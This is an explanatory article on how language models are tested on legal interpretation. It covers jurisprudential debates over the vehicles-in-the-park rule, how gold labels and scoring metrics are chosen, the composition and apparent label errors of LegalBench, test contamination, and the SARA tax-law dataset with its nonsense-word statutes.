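# Evaluating language models on statutory and legal interpretation

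## What an interpretation test asks and how answers are scored

Tests of legal interpretation measure how well a language model can read statutes (laws enacted by a legislature), contracts and other legal texts. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned to produce text from large amounts of it. The tester gives the model a legal text and a question about it, then compares the model's answer with one that the tester treats as correct. Choosing that correct answer is the hard part, because competent lawyers often disagree about what a text means. They can disagree even about a rule as short as "No vehicles in the park."

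Hardly anyone would dispute that the rule bans a car. A bicycle is less clear because it has wheels and carries a person, but many people take "vehicle" to mean something with an engine. An ambulance that drives in to collect an injured jogger is certainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a rule like this one should keep it out.

In the car case, a reader only has to apply a clear rule to the facts. When the rule comes from a statute, that task is statutory reasoning. Legal interpretation is the task of deciding what the text means, usually in order to apply it. The two tasks overlap, and lawyers do not use the term "legal interpretation" consistently. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) describes a broad usage, which covers every attempt to work out what a legal text means, and a narrow one, which covers only attempts that begin in doubt. On the narrow usage, the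 car case needs no interpretation. The paper also lists sources of doubt that fit the other two cases well. The bicycle case involves imprecise wording, while in the ambulance case a first reading leads to bad consequences or fits poorly with what the lawmakers plausibly wanted.

A high score on questions like the one about the car is evidence that a model can follow rules, but it is little evidence of how well the model handles questions like the one about the bicycle.

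### Words and purposes

American courts usually begin with a text's ordinary meaning, the meaning an ordinary speaker of the language would give it in context. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, notes that all nine justices then on the US Supreme Court had invoked the idea. To find the ordinary meaning, judges consult their own sense of English, dictionaries, occasionally children's books such as Dr. Seuss's, and large searchable collections of newspapers and other everyday writing.

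Judges who agree to follow a word's ordinary meaning often still disagree about what that meaning is. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered a gun in exchange for drugs, and the Court had to decide whether he had "used" a firearm. The majority thought that he had, based on the word's natural meaning. Justice Antonin Scalia also relied on ordinary meaning, but dissented. He wrote that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's silver-handled stick on display in the hall.

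Two theories dominate the argument over what judges should do from there. Textualists ask what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the disputed words, and give weight to a statute's purpose only as far as it shows in the text. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with the statute, and are more willing to consult records of legislative debates. Both sides say they are carrying out the will of Congress. The two camps also overlap. Justice Elena Kagan declared in 2015 that "we're all textualists now", then wrote in a 2022 dissent that she seemed to have been wrong.

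The correct answer can depend on the theory of interpretation. Janeček and Sartor imagine a park guardian who stops a small boy, Tom, on his bicycle. The guardian argues from ordinary language that "vehicle" covers anything that can carry a person. Tom argues from purpose that letting children's bicycles in helps families enjoy the park and does little harm. In Janeček and Sartor's formal model of the two arguments, Tom wins because they rank the argument from purpose above the one from ordinary language. If the ranking were reversed, the guardian would win. Anyone who writes a test with a correct answer for Tom's bicycle has therefore also chosen a ranking, knowingly or not.

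### Whether hard cases have right answers

Legal philosophers have argued over a rule banning vehicles from a park since Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, asked whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. Hart argued that a general word such as "vehicle" must have some standard instances to which it clearly applies, or people could not communicate at all. These instances form the rule's core. Debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others, form what he called the penumbra. Logic cannot settle these cases, because the question is whether they fall under the rule at all, and someone has to take responsibility for deciding that. In Hart's view, judges have discretion in these cases and use it somewhat as a legislator would.

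Hart was replying to the American legal realists, some of whom thought that legal rules settled very little. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Hart's belief that the realists had spent too long on difficult appeals and had mistaken these cases for the whole of the law. At least one realist, Karl Llewellyn, knew that litigated cases were unusual. He compared their place among all disputes to that of homicidal mania or sleeping sickness in normal life. Because courts publish their decisions, appeals are an easy source of test questions for language models, but they over-represent the penumbra. A model's score on them could badly understate how it would do on everyday questions, where the law is mostly clear.

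The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked the other half of Hart's picture, the secure core. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a standard vehicle, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer's reply seems right. He says the example has force only because the truck is plainly a vehicle, and there would have been no puzzle if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies. Words have meaning before anyone asks about a rule's purpose, but whether that meaning should prevail remains an open question.

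*Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) shows how far apart the answers to those two questions can be. A New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit under the will of the grandfather he had killed. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him inherit and the dissent disagreed. A test built on *Riggs* would need opposite correct answers to "What do the words of the statute provide?" and "Who gets the property?"

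Ronald Dworkin, another American philosopher of law, denied that judges in hard cases have the kind of discretion Hart gave them. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) argued against critics who held that some cases have no right answer. One version of their claim is that there is a gap between "yes" and "no" in which neither is correct. Dworkin replied that the legal concepts at issue tie a person's rights to an official's duty, which leaves no such gap. Another version relies on the vagueness of words. Dworkin replied that a vague word in a statute need not make the law itself vague, because judges also have principles for reading such words. His thesis remains contested. An article in the Australian legal journal Hearsay explains that on Dworkin's view an ideal judge, whom he called Hercules, would always find the right answer, while ordinary judges lack the time and talent and may well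 miss it.

The dispute matters less to someone building a test than one might expect, because on either view a court's ruling of "yes" does not show that "yes" was the only correct reading at the time. If Hart is right, the court's ruling on the bicycle was a choice, and a model that gives the other answer has not misread anything. Dworkin's view implies that there was a correct answer, but the court may have got it wrong.

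### Recorded outcomes that could have been different

Legal indeterminacy means that the legal materials (statutes, precedents and so on) do not settle a legal question on one answer. A separate problem arises when researchers use past outcomes as correct answers. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, use the term label indeterminacy for cases in a dataset whose outcome depended on somebody's intervention, so that it could have been different or nobody can know what it would have been otherwise. The simplest example is a settlement, because no court rules and nobody can know how one would have ruled. Dropping the settled cases does not solve this problem, because parties do not settle at random and the remaining cases are an unrepresentative sample.

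Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a driver is fined for taking her car into the park, contests the fine, and settles with the city for half. The law was clear, but there is no court ruling. Now suppose the country's highest court rules, after a long argument, that bicycles are vehicles. The outcome is final and on record, but the legal materials may not have settled the question before the court ruled.

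Steging and Zbiegień tested how much this matters in practice, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases, and a few go on to the Grand Chamber, where 17 judges make the final decision. The researchers treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct and the Chamber's as indeterminate, because the Grand Chamber might have ruled otherwise. They trained a text classifier to predict violations from the facts and tried nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, training the classifier seven times for each.

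Researchers in the field usually take the Chamber's judgments at face value. Models trained that way averaged −4.7 on the Grand Chamber cases, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases averaged 18.7. On the Chamber's own cases, the first group did better, averaging 14.4 to the second group's 0.1. The test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases, and scores on them varied widely from run to run, so the exact gap is unreliable. All of these models also performed poorly. Still, the choice of test cases determined which training method looked better.

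### The parts of a test item

An item in an interpretation test usually has five parts. For the bicycle they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | "No vehicles in the park." |
| Facts | Dana rides a bicycle through the park gate. |
| Question | Has Dana broken the rule? Answer yes or no. |
| Gold label | Yes |
| Scoring rule | One point if the answer matches the gold label, otherwise none |

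The gold label is the answer recorded as correct for one item. Ground truth is the broader term for whatever standard of correctness a test uses, whether or not that standard gives the true reading of the text.

The "Yes" in the table has no source, but a real test needs one for its answers. Designers can avoid unclear cases such as the bicycle and keep to questions with one correct answer, as LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, mostly does. They can also survey ordinary people, as researchers have done for the word "vehicle", use a court's ruling, or hire lawyers to label the items. These sources can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Schauer points out that words such as "contract", "speech" and "trespass" have one plain meaning among lawyers and another outside the law, so a panel of lawyers and a survey of the public can produce different gold labels.

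The same problem was easier to see in older legal software. In the rule-based systems that Janeček and Sartor describe, a programmer could add a rule that any bicycle is a vehicle. The programmer thereby decided the question for every official who used the system, including the official faced with Tom. A test designer who types "Yes" into the fourth row of the table similarly decides which answer counts as correct for every model that takes the test.

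The scoring rule also affects what the test measures. Janeček and Sartor put the park question to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, asking whether the ban included bicycles. The chatbot considered several purposes the ban might serve, identified which would support banning bicycles, and concluded, "Often yes, but not always." Many lawyers would be content with that answer, but the scoring rule in the table gives it no points. If the tester insists on a single word, the score no longer reflects the reasoning that made the answer useful.

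### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. On a test with 90 items labeled "no" and 10 labeled "yes", a model that always answers "no" scores 90%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the model's accuracy on each class of answer:

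balanced accuracy = (accuracy on "yes" items + accuracy on "no" items) / 2

The model that always answers "no" gets 100% of the "no" items and 0% of the "yes" items right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip would get on average. A model that gets 81 of the 90 "no" items and 8 of the 10 "yes" items right has a plain accuracy of 89%, one point below the first model's 90%. Its balanced accuracy is much higher, at (90% + 80%) / 2, or 85%.

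Lopsided data of this kind is common in law. The court had found a violation in 87.48% of the Chamber cases that Steging and Zbiegień had for training. Balanced accuracy, though, gives each item in the rarer class a lot of weight. With only ten "yes" items, the answer to one of them moves the score by five points.

Both measures treat an answer as right or wrong, while calibration concerns how sure the model is. A tester can ask the model to state a probability, or can compute one from the numbers the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as possible next words. A model is usually called well calibrated if, among all the items to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes", the gold label is "yes" about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. On the 100-item test, where ten items have the gold label "yes", a model that answered "10% likely to be yes" to every question would be perfectly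 calibrated but would not help anyone identify those ten.

For contested texts, researchers also use "calibration" in a second sense, to mean how closely the model's probabilities match the spread of human answers. If 60 of 100 readers say that a bicycle is a vehicle, a model that assigns that answer a probability of 60% matches them. A model that assigns it 98% would be scored as correct against the majority's answer, but its probability would not reflect the 40 readers who disagreed.

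The last measure applies first of all to the people who write the labels. When two annotators label the same items independently, the simplest check is how often they agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance alone would give. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both say "yes" half the time, they will agree on 50% of items by chance, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If both say "no" about 82% of the time, chance agreement rises to roughly 70%, and the same 80% gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33.

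If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 items "yes" but never pick the same ones, they still agree on 80 items, all marked "no". Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is slightly below zero, which is fair because they never agreed on a "yes".

Researchers compute kappa between a model and a human in the same way. A low kappa is harder to interpret in law than in most fields. The annotators may have been careless, their instructions may have been unclear, or they may have read a penumbral text carefully and still disagreed. A high kappa is also ambiguous. Schauer recalls that umpires in the American League and the National League used to call different strike zones, although both groups claimed to be reading the same words in the same rule book. Two American League umpires labelling pitches would probably have had an excellent kappa, but an umpire from each league would have had a lower one under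 the same rules.

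## LegalBench: interpretation tasks with one correct answer

LegalBench is a public collection of 162 tasks for testing language models on legal work. Each task is a set of similar items, such as 1,222 contract clauses with the same yes-or-no question about each. LegalBench excludes questions like the one about the bicycle. It classifies more than two thirds of its tasks as interpretation, and nearly all of those concern contracts and company policies rather than statutes.

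### How the benchmark came together

The project began with a public call for tasks in August 2022. According to *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), academics, practising lawyers and researchers in law and computing contributed datasets, which the project vetted for legal correctness. The project has 40 contributors, according to its Stanford website, Hazy Research's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*. Contributors offered tasks they found "interesting", such as exercises law students have to master, or "useful", such as contract review that a firm might actually give to a model.

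The tasks draw on 36 bodies of text. Some are existing research datasets that the LegalBench team reworked, some are collections that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own studies and never released, and the rest are new. The expense of hand-coding helps explain why so much of LegalBench reuses earlier work. CUAD, for example, is a set of 500 commercial contracts with up to 41 types of clause marked in them, and the CUAD paper puts the cost of a dataset that size at about $2 million.

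LegalBench changed what CUAD measures. In the original dataset, much of the difficulty was finding the relevant clause in a contract that could run past a hundred pages. Most language models in 2022 could take in only a few pages at a time, so LegalBench removes the search and gives the model a single clause to classify by type.

LegalBench sorts its tasks by the steps of what American lawyers call IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. A lawyer spots the legal issue in some facts, recalls the rule that governs it, applies the rule to the facts and reaches a conclusion. An issue-spotting task might give the model a post from a legal-advice forum and ask whether it concerns public benefits, and a rule-recall task might ask for the four requirements for a class action. The same 12 tasks test both application and conclusion. Only the outcome counts when they test conclusion, but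 for application the model must also explain its answer, and a grader with legal training reads the explanation.

Two more types of task fit the scheme less well. Rhetorical-understanding tasks are about legal argument. One example is deciding whether a sentence in a court's opinion defines a term. In interpretation tasks, the model reads a legal text and has to extract a piece of information from it, answer a question about it or categorize it.

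LegalBench uses the word "interpretation" broadly. The narrow usage that Janeček and Sartor describe requires interpretation to begin in doubt, and hardly any of LegalBench's interpretation tasks meet that requirement.

### Mostly contracts

The LegalBench paper puts the number of interpretation tasks at 119 in one place and 118 in another. The lower figure is probably right, because together with the paper's lists of the other types (17 issue-spotting, 5 rule-recall, 12 shared by application and conclusion, 10 rhetorical) it adds up to 162. It also matches a count by source:

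| Source | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CUAD | 38 | Say whether a contract clause is of a given type |
| MAUD | 34 | Answer multiple-choice questions about merger agreements |
| ContractNLI | 14 | Say whether a contract excerpt fits a given statement |
| Supply-chain disclosures | 10 | Say whether a company's disclosure contains a given kind of information |
| OPP-115 | 9 | Say whether a privacy-policy clause discusses a given issue |
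| Other contract tasks | 5 | Various, including insurance claims and unfair terms of service |
| Securities complaints | 3 | Pick out the names of the parties to a lawsuit |
| Other privacy-policy tasks | 2 | Answer questions about a policy, or say whether a clause answers one |
| SARA | 2 | Apply sections of the tax code |
| Private right of action | 1 | Say whether a statute lets private parties sue |

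Contracts and privacy policies account for 102 of the 118 interpretation tasks. Guha and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how common these documents are and how much money is at stake in them. They count only three tasks with statutory text in the whole benchmark, presumably the two from SARA and the one on private rights of action. If every task counts equally in the interpretation average, a model could score zero on all three and still average 97% by scoring perfectly on the rest.

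Two LegalBench tasks cover methods that judges use to read statutes, but they are classed as rhetorical understanding rather than interpretation. In each, the model reads a passage of judicial reasoning and decides whether the passage relies on a particular textualist tool, a dictionary in one task and plain meaning in the other. A model can do well on both without working out what a statute means.

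### One item from prompt to score

The LegalBench paper's example of an interpretation item comes from CUAD. The prompt begins with the question of whether a clause gives a party the right to audit the other side's books, records or premises to make sure it is complying with the contract. The clause follows, beginning "We shall have the right at all times to access the information system" and going on to let "us" retrieve, analyze, download and use everything stored there. The model writes its answer, and the gold label is "Yes". LegalBench prompts can also include up to eight solved examples before the clause.

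Generation stops at the end of the line, and an answer earns credit only if it matches the label, so a hedged answer such as "Probably, if the point is to check compliance" would earn nothing. Answers in the wrong format also earn nothing, which is why Vicuna-7B, a small open model, averaged 28.1 on interpretation, the lowest of the 20 models in the study. Guha and colleagues attribute this score to the model's tendency to produce blank spaces and random characters.

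The task score is balanced accuracy. For the CUAD tasks, it is close to plain accuracy because the designers matched the clauses of each type with an equal number from other types. The audit task has 1,222 items, so one answer changes its score by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A careful reader of this clause could defend "No" as well as "Yes". There is a good case for "Yes", because anyone who can go through all of the other side's files can check whether that side is keeping to the contract. But the clause doesn't mention compliance, and it also allows "us" to use the software and data, which sounds more like a provision for running the business than for inspecting it. A lawyer with the full contract could look at the surrounding clauses, but the model is given only this sentence.

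The appendix prints another "Yes" example for the same task, and its label is harder to defend. Under that clause, only an independent public accountant may conduct audits under the section in question. This limits an audit right that some other clause must have granted, but doesn't itself grant one. The example for liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance for breaking a contract) has the same problem. The question is whether the clause awards such damages, but the clause only declares that the liquidated damages provision is not an adequate remedy for certain breaches. In both examples, the clause is about the right topic, but "Yes" is a poor answer to the question in the prompt. The reworking probably caused this, because the original annotators marked passages within whole contracts, where a sentence about who conducts the audits plainly belongs with the audit provisions.

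The "No" items make the task easier still. They are random clauses of other types, so the model could answer mostly by noticing whether a clause is about audits or about, say, warranties or governing law. A harder test would include clauses that discuss audits without granting a right to one, but as the accountant example shows, the dataset can label those "Yes".

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) addresses a more extreme version of this problem in tests built from court registries, where the text sometimes contains the answer. If a decision opens with "Cour de cassation" and the task is to name the type of court, a high score shows only that the model can find the label. The paper proposes two checks: searching the inputs for the label's name, and removing the name and asking the same model again. CUAD clauses reveal the answer less obviously, and the one about the information system never uses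 the word "audit". A lawyer would also sort clauses partly by recognising the word. Still, running both checks on the CUAD tasks would show how much of a model's score depends on a few telltale words.

### Scores in 2023 and 2026

Guha and colleagues tested 20 models in 2023. On the interpretation tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 75.2, its predecessor GPT-3.5 averaged 72.6, and Anthropic's Claude-1 averaged 67.4. The best of the 17 smaller open models, Google's Flan-T5-XXL, averaged 64.4, close to Claude-1. These models are long out of date, but the pattern in their results is still useful.

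Scores vary widely between the sources that make up the averages. On the 38 CUAD tasks, all three commercial models averaged at least 88%, and on private rights of action GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both reached 90%. On the supply-chain disclosures, which are one or two pages long, the commercial models averaged about 75%. On the merger agreements in MAUD, GPT-4 scored only 47.8%. Without the 34 MAUD tasks, GPT-4's interpretation average would rise from 75.2% to about 86%. The average therefore depends on the mix of easy classification tasks and much harder multiple-choice questions, and a benchmark with a different mix of contracts would have given the same model a different score.

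The wording of the prompt also affected scores. In a small experiment on five tasks, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 instructions either in the technical language written for legally trained annotators or in plain English. GPT-3.5 scored higher with plain English on four of the tasks, by as much as 21 points of balanced accuracy. It scored substantially lower with plain English on the fifth, a ContractNLI task about what a party may keep after an agreement ends. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were only 2.6 points apart on interpretation overall, so different prompts could plausibly have reversed their order. The researchers describe their scores as a lower bound.

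Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, runs a public *LegalBench* leaderboard that covers current models. On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. These are overall scores across several types of reasoning, so they cannot be compared with the interpretation averages from 2023.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, or so near the maximum attainable, that it no longer tells them apart. LegalBench looks close to that point, since the top ten models on the leaderboard are within 1.6 points of each other and progress in other areas barely shows in the scores. A November 2025 version of Gemini 3 Pro scores 87.03%, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.2 is more than three points behind GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 does slightly worse when it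 reasons at length before answering. The order near the top therefore means little, though the benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones such as GPT-3.5, which scores 64.37%.

### Wrong answers or wrong labels

No model on the leaderboard scores above 89%. Either some questions are hard for every model, or some of the gold labels are wrong, in which case a model loses points for reading the text correctly.

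Some labels are questionable, most clearly in the task on unfair terms of service, where the model has to assign a clause to one of eight types or to "Other". The LegalBench paper prints nine examples, and at least seven have labels that do not fit. A clause sending disputes to binding arbitration is labelled "Contract by using", which is meant for terms that bind people because they use a service. A clause choosing Irish law is labelled "Limitation of liability", and one about taking down users' content is labelled "Jurisdiction". Each type's name appears exactly once, on what looks like the wrong clause. This pattern looks more like a processing step that attached the right list of names in the wrong order than like careless annotation.

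The mistake may affect only the printed examples. If it is also in the test data, a model that classified every clause correctly would match the labels only for "Other", and its balanced accuracy over the nine classes would be about 11%. Its plain accuracy would be about 91%, because "Other" makes up 3,454 of the 3,813 test items. This is one task among 118, so the error would lower that model's interpretation average by less than a point, which is too little to explain the ceiling on its own.

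Vals AI gives a milder example from the rule-recall tasks. The question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, and the expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model's answer put Rule 5 first and mentioned Rule 4 further down, and it was marked incorrect. Vals AI concedes that the question is tricky, since both rules deal with notice and the wording does not specify which notice. The label is defensible, but the question is less clear than a one-answer test requires.

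Both problems also occur in benchmarks outside law. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to find suspicious items in general benchmarks. The method estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Reading the flagged items by hand revealed errors that later benchmarks had copied from their sources, because everyone treated the original labels as settled, and items with no stable best answer, some of which depended on a convention. LegalBench is at risk of the first problem because so many of its tasks are reworked datasets, and of the second because lawyers disagree about legal interpretation.

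The overall score does not show how much of the gap is due to wrong labels. Examining the items that leading models miss would help. If models from rival companies give the same answer and it differs from the label, the label is worth rechecking, preferably by lawyers who have not seen it. If the models' wrong answers are scattered, the models are more likely to be at fault. Agreement among models would not prove them right, since they learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes.

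### Test items in the training data

Label errors lower scores, but contamination can raise them, because a model may have seen the test items, perhaps with their answers, in its training data. Guha and colleagues acknowledged this risk and recorded which tasks were already online before they released the benchmark. By their list, 100 of the 118 interpretation tasks came from datasets that other researchers had already published, and the task on private rights of action was also already online. The remaining 17 first appeared online with LegalBench in 2023, so a model trained since then could have seen any of the 118.

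Exposure does not prove that a model memorised anything, and the 2023 results do not show whether memorisation raised scores. GPT-4 did better on the published CUAD clauses than on the unpublished supply-chain disclosures, as we would expect if contamination had helped it. But the disclosures are also about ten times as long as a typical CUAD clause, which could explain the gap. GPT-4 did badly on MAUD, which was also public by then, but MAUD had come out so recently that the model may never have seen it.

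*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests for memorisation more directly, using SARA, the source of two LegalBench tasks. It hypothesises that recent models do well in law partly because they have memorised test data. The researchers give a model multiple-choice questions in which one option matches the original dataset, and ask it to pick that option. A model that has never seen the dataset should do no better than chance, after adjusting for any tendency to favour a particular position, such as the first option. They measure performance above chance with kappa. A model could recognise an item without benefiting from it, so the researchers also wrote new test cases with a similar legal structure. A model that relied on memory should do worse on these.

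Contamination would most undermine the conclusion people want to draw from a high score, that the model can read a clause it has never seen. A firm can avoid this problem by testing the model on the firm's own unpublished contracts. Guha and colleagues recommend that anyone planning to use a model for legal work collect and check their own data, regardless of contamination.

### Where "reasonable minds may differ"

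LegalBench's main limit is that it does not help evaluate legal reasoning that involves degrees of correctness, or questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". The LegalBench paper states this limit and acknowledges that such questions are common in law. The benchmark also leaves out long documents, languages other than English, most law outside the United States, and reasoning by analogy from earlier cases.

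One way to give a question a single correct answer is to define its key term, as the J.Crew blocker task does. In 2016 the retailer J.Crew moved valuable intellectual property into a subsidiary that its existing lenders could not reach, and then borrowed against it. Many loan agreements now contain a clause to prevent this. For the task, a clause counts as a J.Crew blocker if it bars transfers of intellectual property to such subsidiaries, requires the lenders' consent for transfers to any subsidiary, or both. Legal experts then labelled 60 real loan provisions. The definition removes most of the need for judgment, just as defining a vehicle as anything with an engine would settle whether the park's rule covers a bicycle.

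Insurance questions are harder to reduce to one correct answer. LegalBench has a task of 138 short items in which the model decides whether a policy covers a claim. Suppose a policy excludes theft from an unlocked car, and a thief takes a laptop from a convertible with its doors locked and its roof down. Two lawyers might agree that the exclusion is unclear and still answer differently. One might say that the wording doesn't settle whether the claim is covered, and the other that it is covered, because courts often resolve doubts about an exclusion in favor of the policyholder. A sentence in LegalBench's citation tasks, taken from a federal appeals court, states that rule. The first lawyer is answering a question about the words and the second a question about who gets paid, much as in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Assigning a gold label to the convertible example would require choosing one of those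 questions.

Even on clear questions, a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. LegalBench scored outcomes and explanations separately on the 12 tasks it uses for both conclusion and application. GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0 on outcomes, but only 58.5% of its explanations were free of errors, and only 44.2% contained the inferences needed to get from the facts to the result. GPT-4 did much better, averaging 89.9 on outcomes, with 82.2% of its explanations free of errors and 79.7% containing the needed inferences. The interpretation tasks score only the answer, so a model that answers "Yes" on the audit clause by working out what access to the files would allow gets the same point as one that relies only on the clause's resemblance to other audit clauses.

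A high LegalBench score is therefore decent evidence that a model can sort short English contract clauses and answer direct questions about them, which is useful because lawyers spend a lot of time and their clients' money on such work. The score is much weaker evidence about statutes, which are covered by only three of the 118 tasks, and almost no evidence about contested texts. A model that answers the bicycle question with a confident "Yes" would get the same LegalBench score as one that sets out both readings and explains what would decide between them, as long as the two models agree on every clear case.

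## SARA and invented statutes: applying rules made unambiguous

Two of the three LegalBench tasks with statutory text come from SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, which tests whether a program can apply sections of US tax law to short stories about taxpayers. For *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) edited the sections and created 376 cases to go with them. Researchers still use SARA six years later, largely because its answers are easy to check, as the designers removed most of the uncertainty that real statutes leave.

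### Nine edited sections

SARA's nine sections cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions, exemptions and employment taxes. Holzenberger and colleagues cut very specific provisions, such as those on employing sailors, and made sure the remaining sections refer only to one another. They kept the original numbering, so section 63 goes from (d) to (f). Congress has also since changed some of the original sections, so SARA's answers are not what a real taxpayer would owe.

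For each subsection, the team wrote one case to which it applies and one to which it does not, producing 276 yes-or-no cases. Each ends with a statement, for example that a given subsection applies to Alice in 2018. The correct label is "Entailment" if the statement follows from the facts and the statute, and "Contradiction" if it does not. A law professor checked that the cases were coherent and plausible. In the other 100 cases, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. The team made these by combining random pairs of the earlier cases and fixing the inconsistencies by hand.

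*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) later explained that SARA was designed to avoid ambiguous meanings. Its statutes are still worded in tax-code English, which the 2020 paper describes as having an "open texture", Hart's term for the vagueness at the edges of general words. The answers are clear mostly because the chosen cases stay well away from those edges.

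### One case, by hand and by program

Section 152(d)(2) lists the relatives who can count as a taxpayer's dependents. Paragraph (A) covers children and their descendants, (B) covers siblings and step-siblings, (C) covers the father, the mother and their ancestors, and (D) covers stepparents.

In one SARA case, Charlie has been Bob's father since 1995, Dorothy is Bob's mother, and Alice married Charlie on August 8, 2018. The statement to judge is that Alice bears a relationship to Bob under paragraph (C). The answer takes four steps:

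1. Bob's parents are Charlie and Dorothy, so (C) covers those two and their ancestors.
2. Alice is not one of Bob's parents, and nothing in the facts makes her an ancestor of one.
3. By marrying Charlie she became Bob's stepmother, which puts her under (D).
4. The statement is about (C), so the answer is no.

Holzenberger and colleagues also translated every subsection and every case by hand into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states rules and facts and then asks the computer to prove something from them. In their format, Alice's marriage becomes four facts:

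```
marriage_(alice_and_charlie).
agent_(alice_and_charlie, alice).
agent_(alice_and_charlie, charlie).
start_(alice_and_charlie, "2018-08-08").
```

The statement becomes a query. Prolog searches for a way to prove that Alice satisfies the rule for (C), finds none and returns "false".

Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. The story does not rule out that Alice adopted Bob, and a lawyer might ask about that before answering, but the program treats an unmentioned adoption as one that did not happen. This convention does as much as the edited statute to give each case a single answer.

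The Prolog version answers all 376 cases correctly. Holzenberger and colleagues offer this as proof that a reasoning program that interpreted the language perfectly could solve the whole dataset. The result also shows that the gold labels are consistent with one formal reading of the text, but it does not rule out other readings a lawyer might accept, because the same team wrote the rules, the cases and the translation.

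The tax cases add arithmetic. One bracket in section 1 sets the tax at $3,315 plus 28% of taxable income above $22,100. On a taxable income of $30,000, that gives:

tax = $3,315 + 0.28 × ($30,000 − $22,100) = $3,315 + $2,212 = $5,527

Most of the reasoning goes into calculating the $30,000. The reader first has to determine whether the taxpayer counts as married, who her dependents are and which deductions she can take, using sections that refer to one another. Some provisions work by substitution. For an unmarried taxpayer, for example, two earlier paragraphs apply with $750 in place of $600.

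The language models of 2020 could not apply these rules. They scored between 48% and 55% on the yes-or-no test cases, where guessing would score 50%, and removing the statute barely changed their scores.

### GPT-3 and statutes made of nonsense

By 2023 the best published score on those cases was 59%. Blair-Stanek and colleagues then tested GPT-3, the OpenAI model family that preceded ChatGPT. They used the 100 yes-or-no test cases and left out the tax amounts because GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic with large numbers. They varied the number of solved examples in the prompt, whether it included the statute, and whether it ended with "Let's think step by step."

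GPT-3 scored highest, at 71%, when given the statute but no examples and no instruction to think. Adding the instruction lowered that score to 65%, but with four solved examples, the same instruction raised the score from 48% to 60%. The margin of error was about eight points either way, so the smaller differences may be noise. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given neither the statute nor any examples.

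Alice's case was one of those GPT-3 got wrong, even with the statute and ten worked examples in the prompt. It correctly worked out that she was Bob's stepmother, but then incorrectly answered that paragraph (C) covered her.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's memory of the real law was interfering with its answers. Without the statute in the prompt, GPT-3 still cited section 152 and wrongly placed brothers and sisters under (A). Given the text of SARA's nine sections without their titles or numbers, it identified eight of them. It could therefore answer a SARA question correctly either by reading the prompt or from memory, and its memory could also mislead it, because SARA's text is an edited version of the real law. The researchers knew of no way to measure how much this affected the results, so they wrote a program that generates statutes out of nonsense words.

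A small statute of this type might read:

> **Section 12. Definition of morvel**
>
> (a) The term "morvel" means any tandrick or any pellow.
>
> (b) The term "tandrick" means any quisp or any dorlan.
>
> (c) The term "pellow" means any vennet or any sarb.

Suppose that Nadia is a vennet, and the question is whether section 12(b) applies to her. It does not, because (b) covers only quisps and dorlans, and nothing makes Nadia either one. Vennets appear only in (c), which makes her a pellow, and (a) makes every pellow a morvel.

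This statute cannot have been in any model's training data, and applying it does not require knowing what a vennet is. There are no borderline vennets, so the statute has no penumbra in Hart's sense.

On statutes of this size, GPT-3 got 78% of the questions right, where guessing would get half. About 97% of the errors the researchers counted on nonsense-word statutes were false positives, in which GPT-3 applied a provision that did not apply. In one example, it correctly placed a person in the class that (c) defines, then wrongly concluded that (b) applied to her. GPT-3 did about equally well when the same definitions came as a list of numbered sentences, so legal formatting was not the difficulty.

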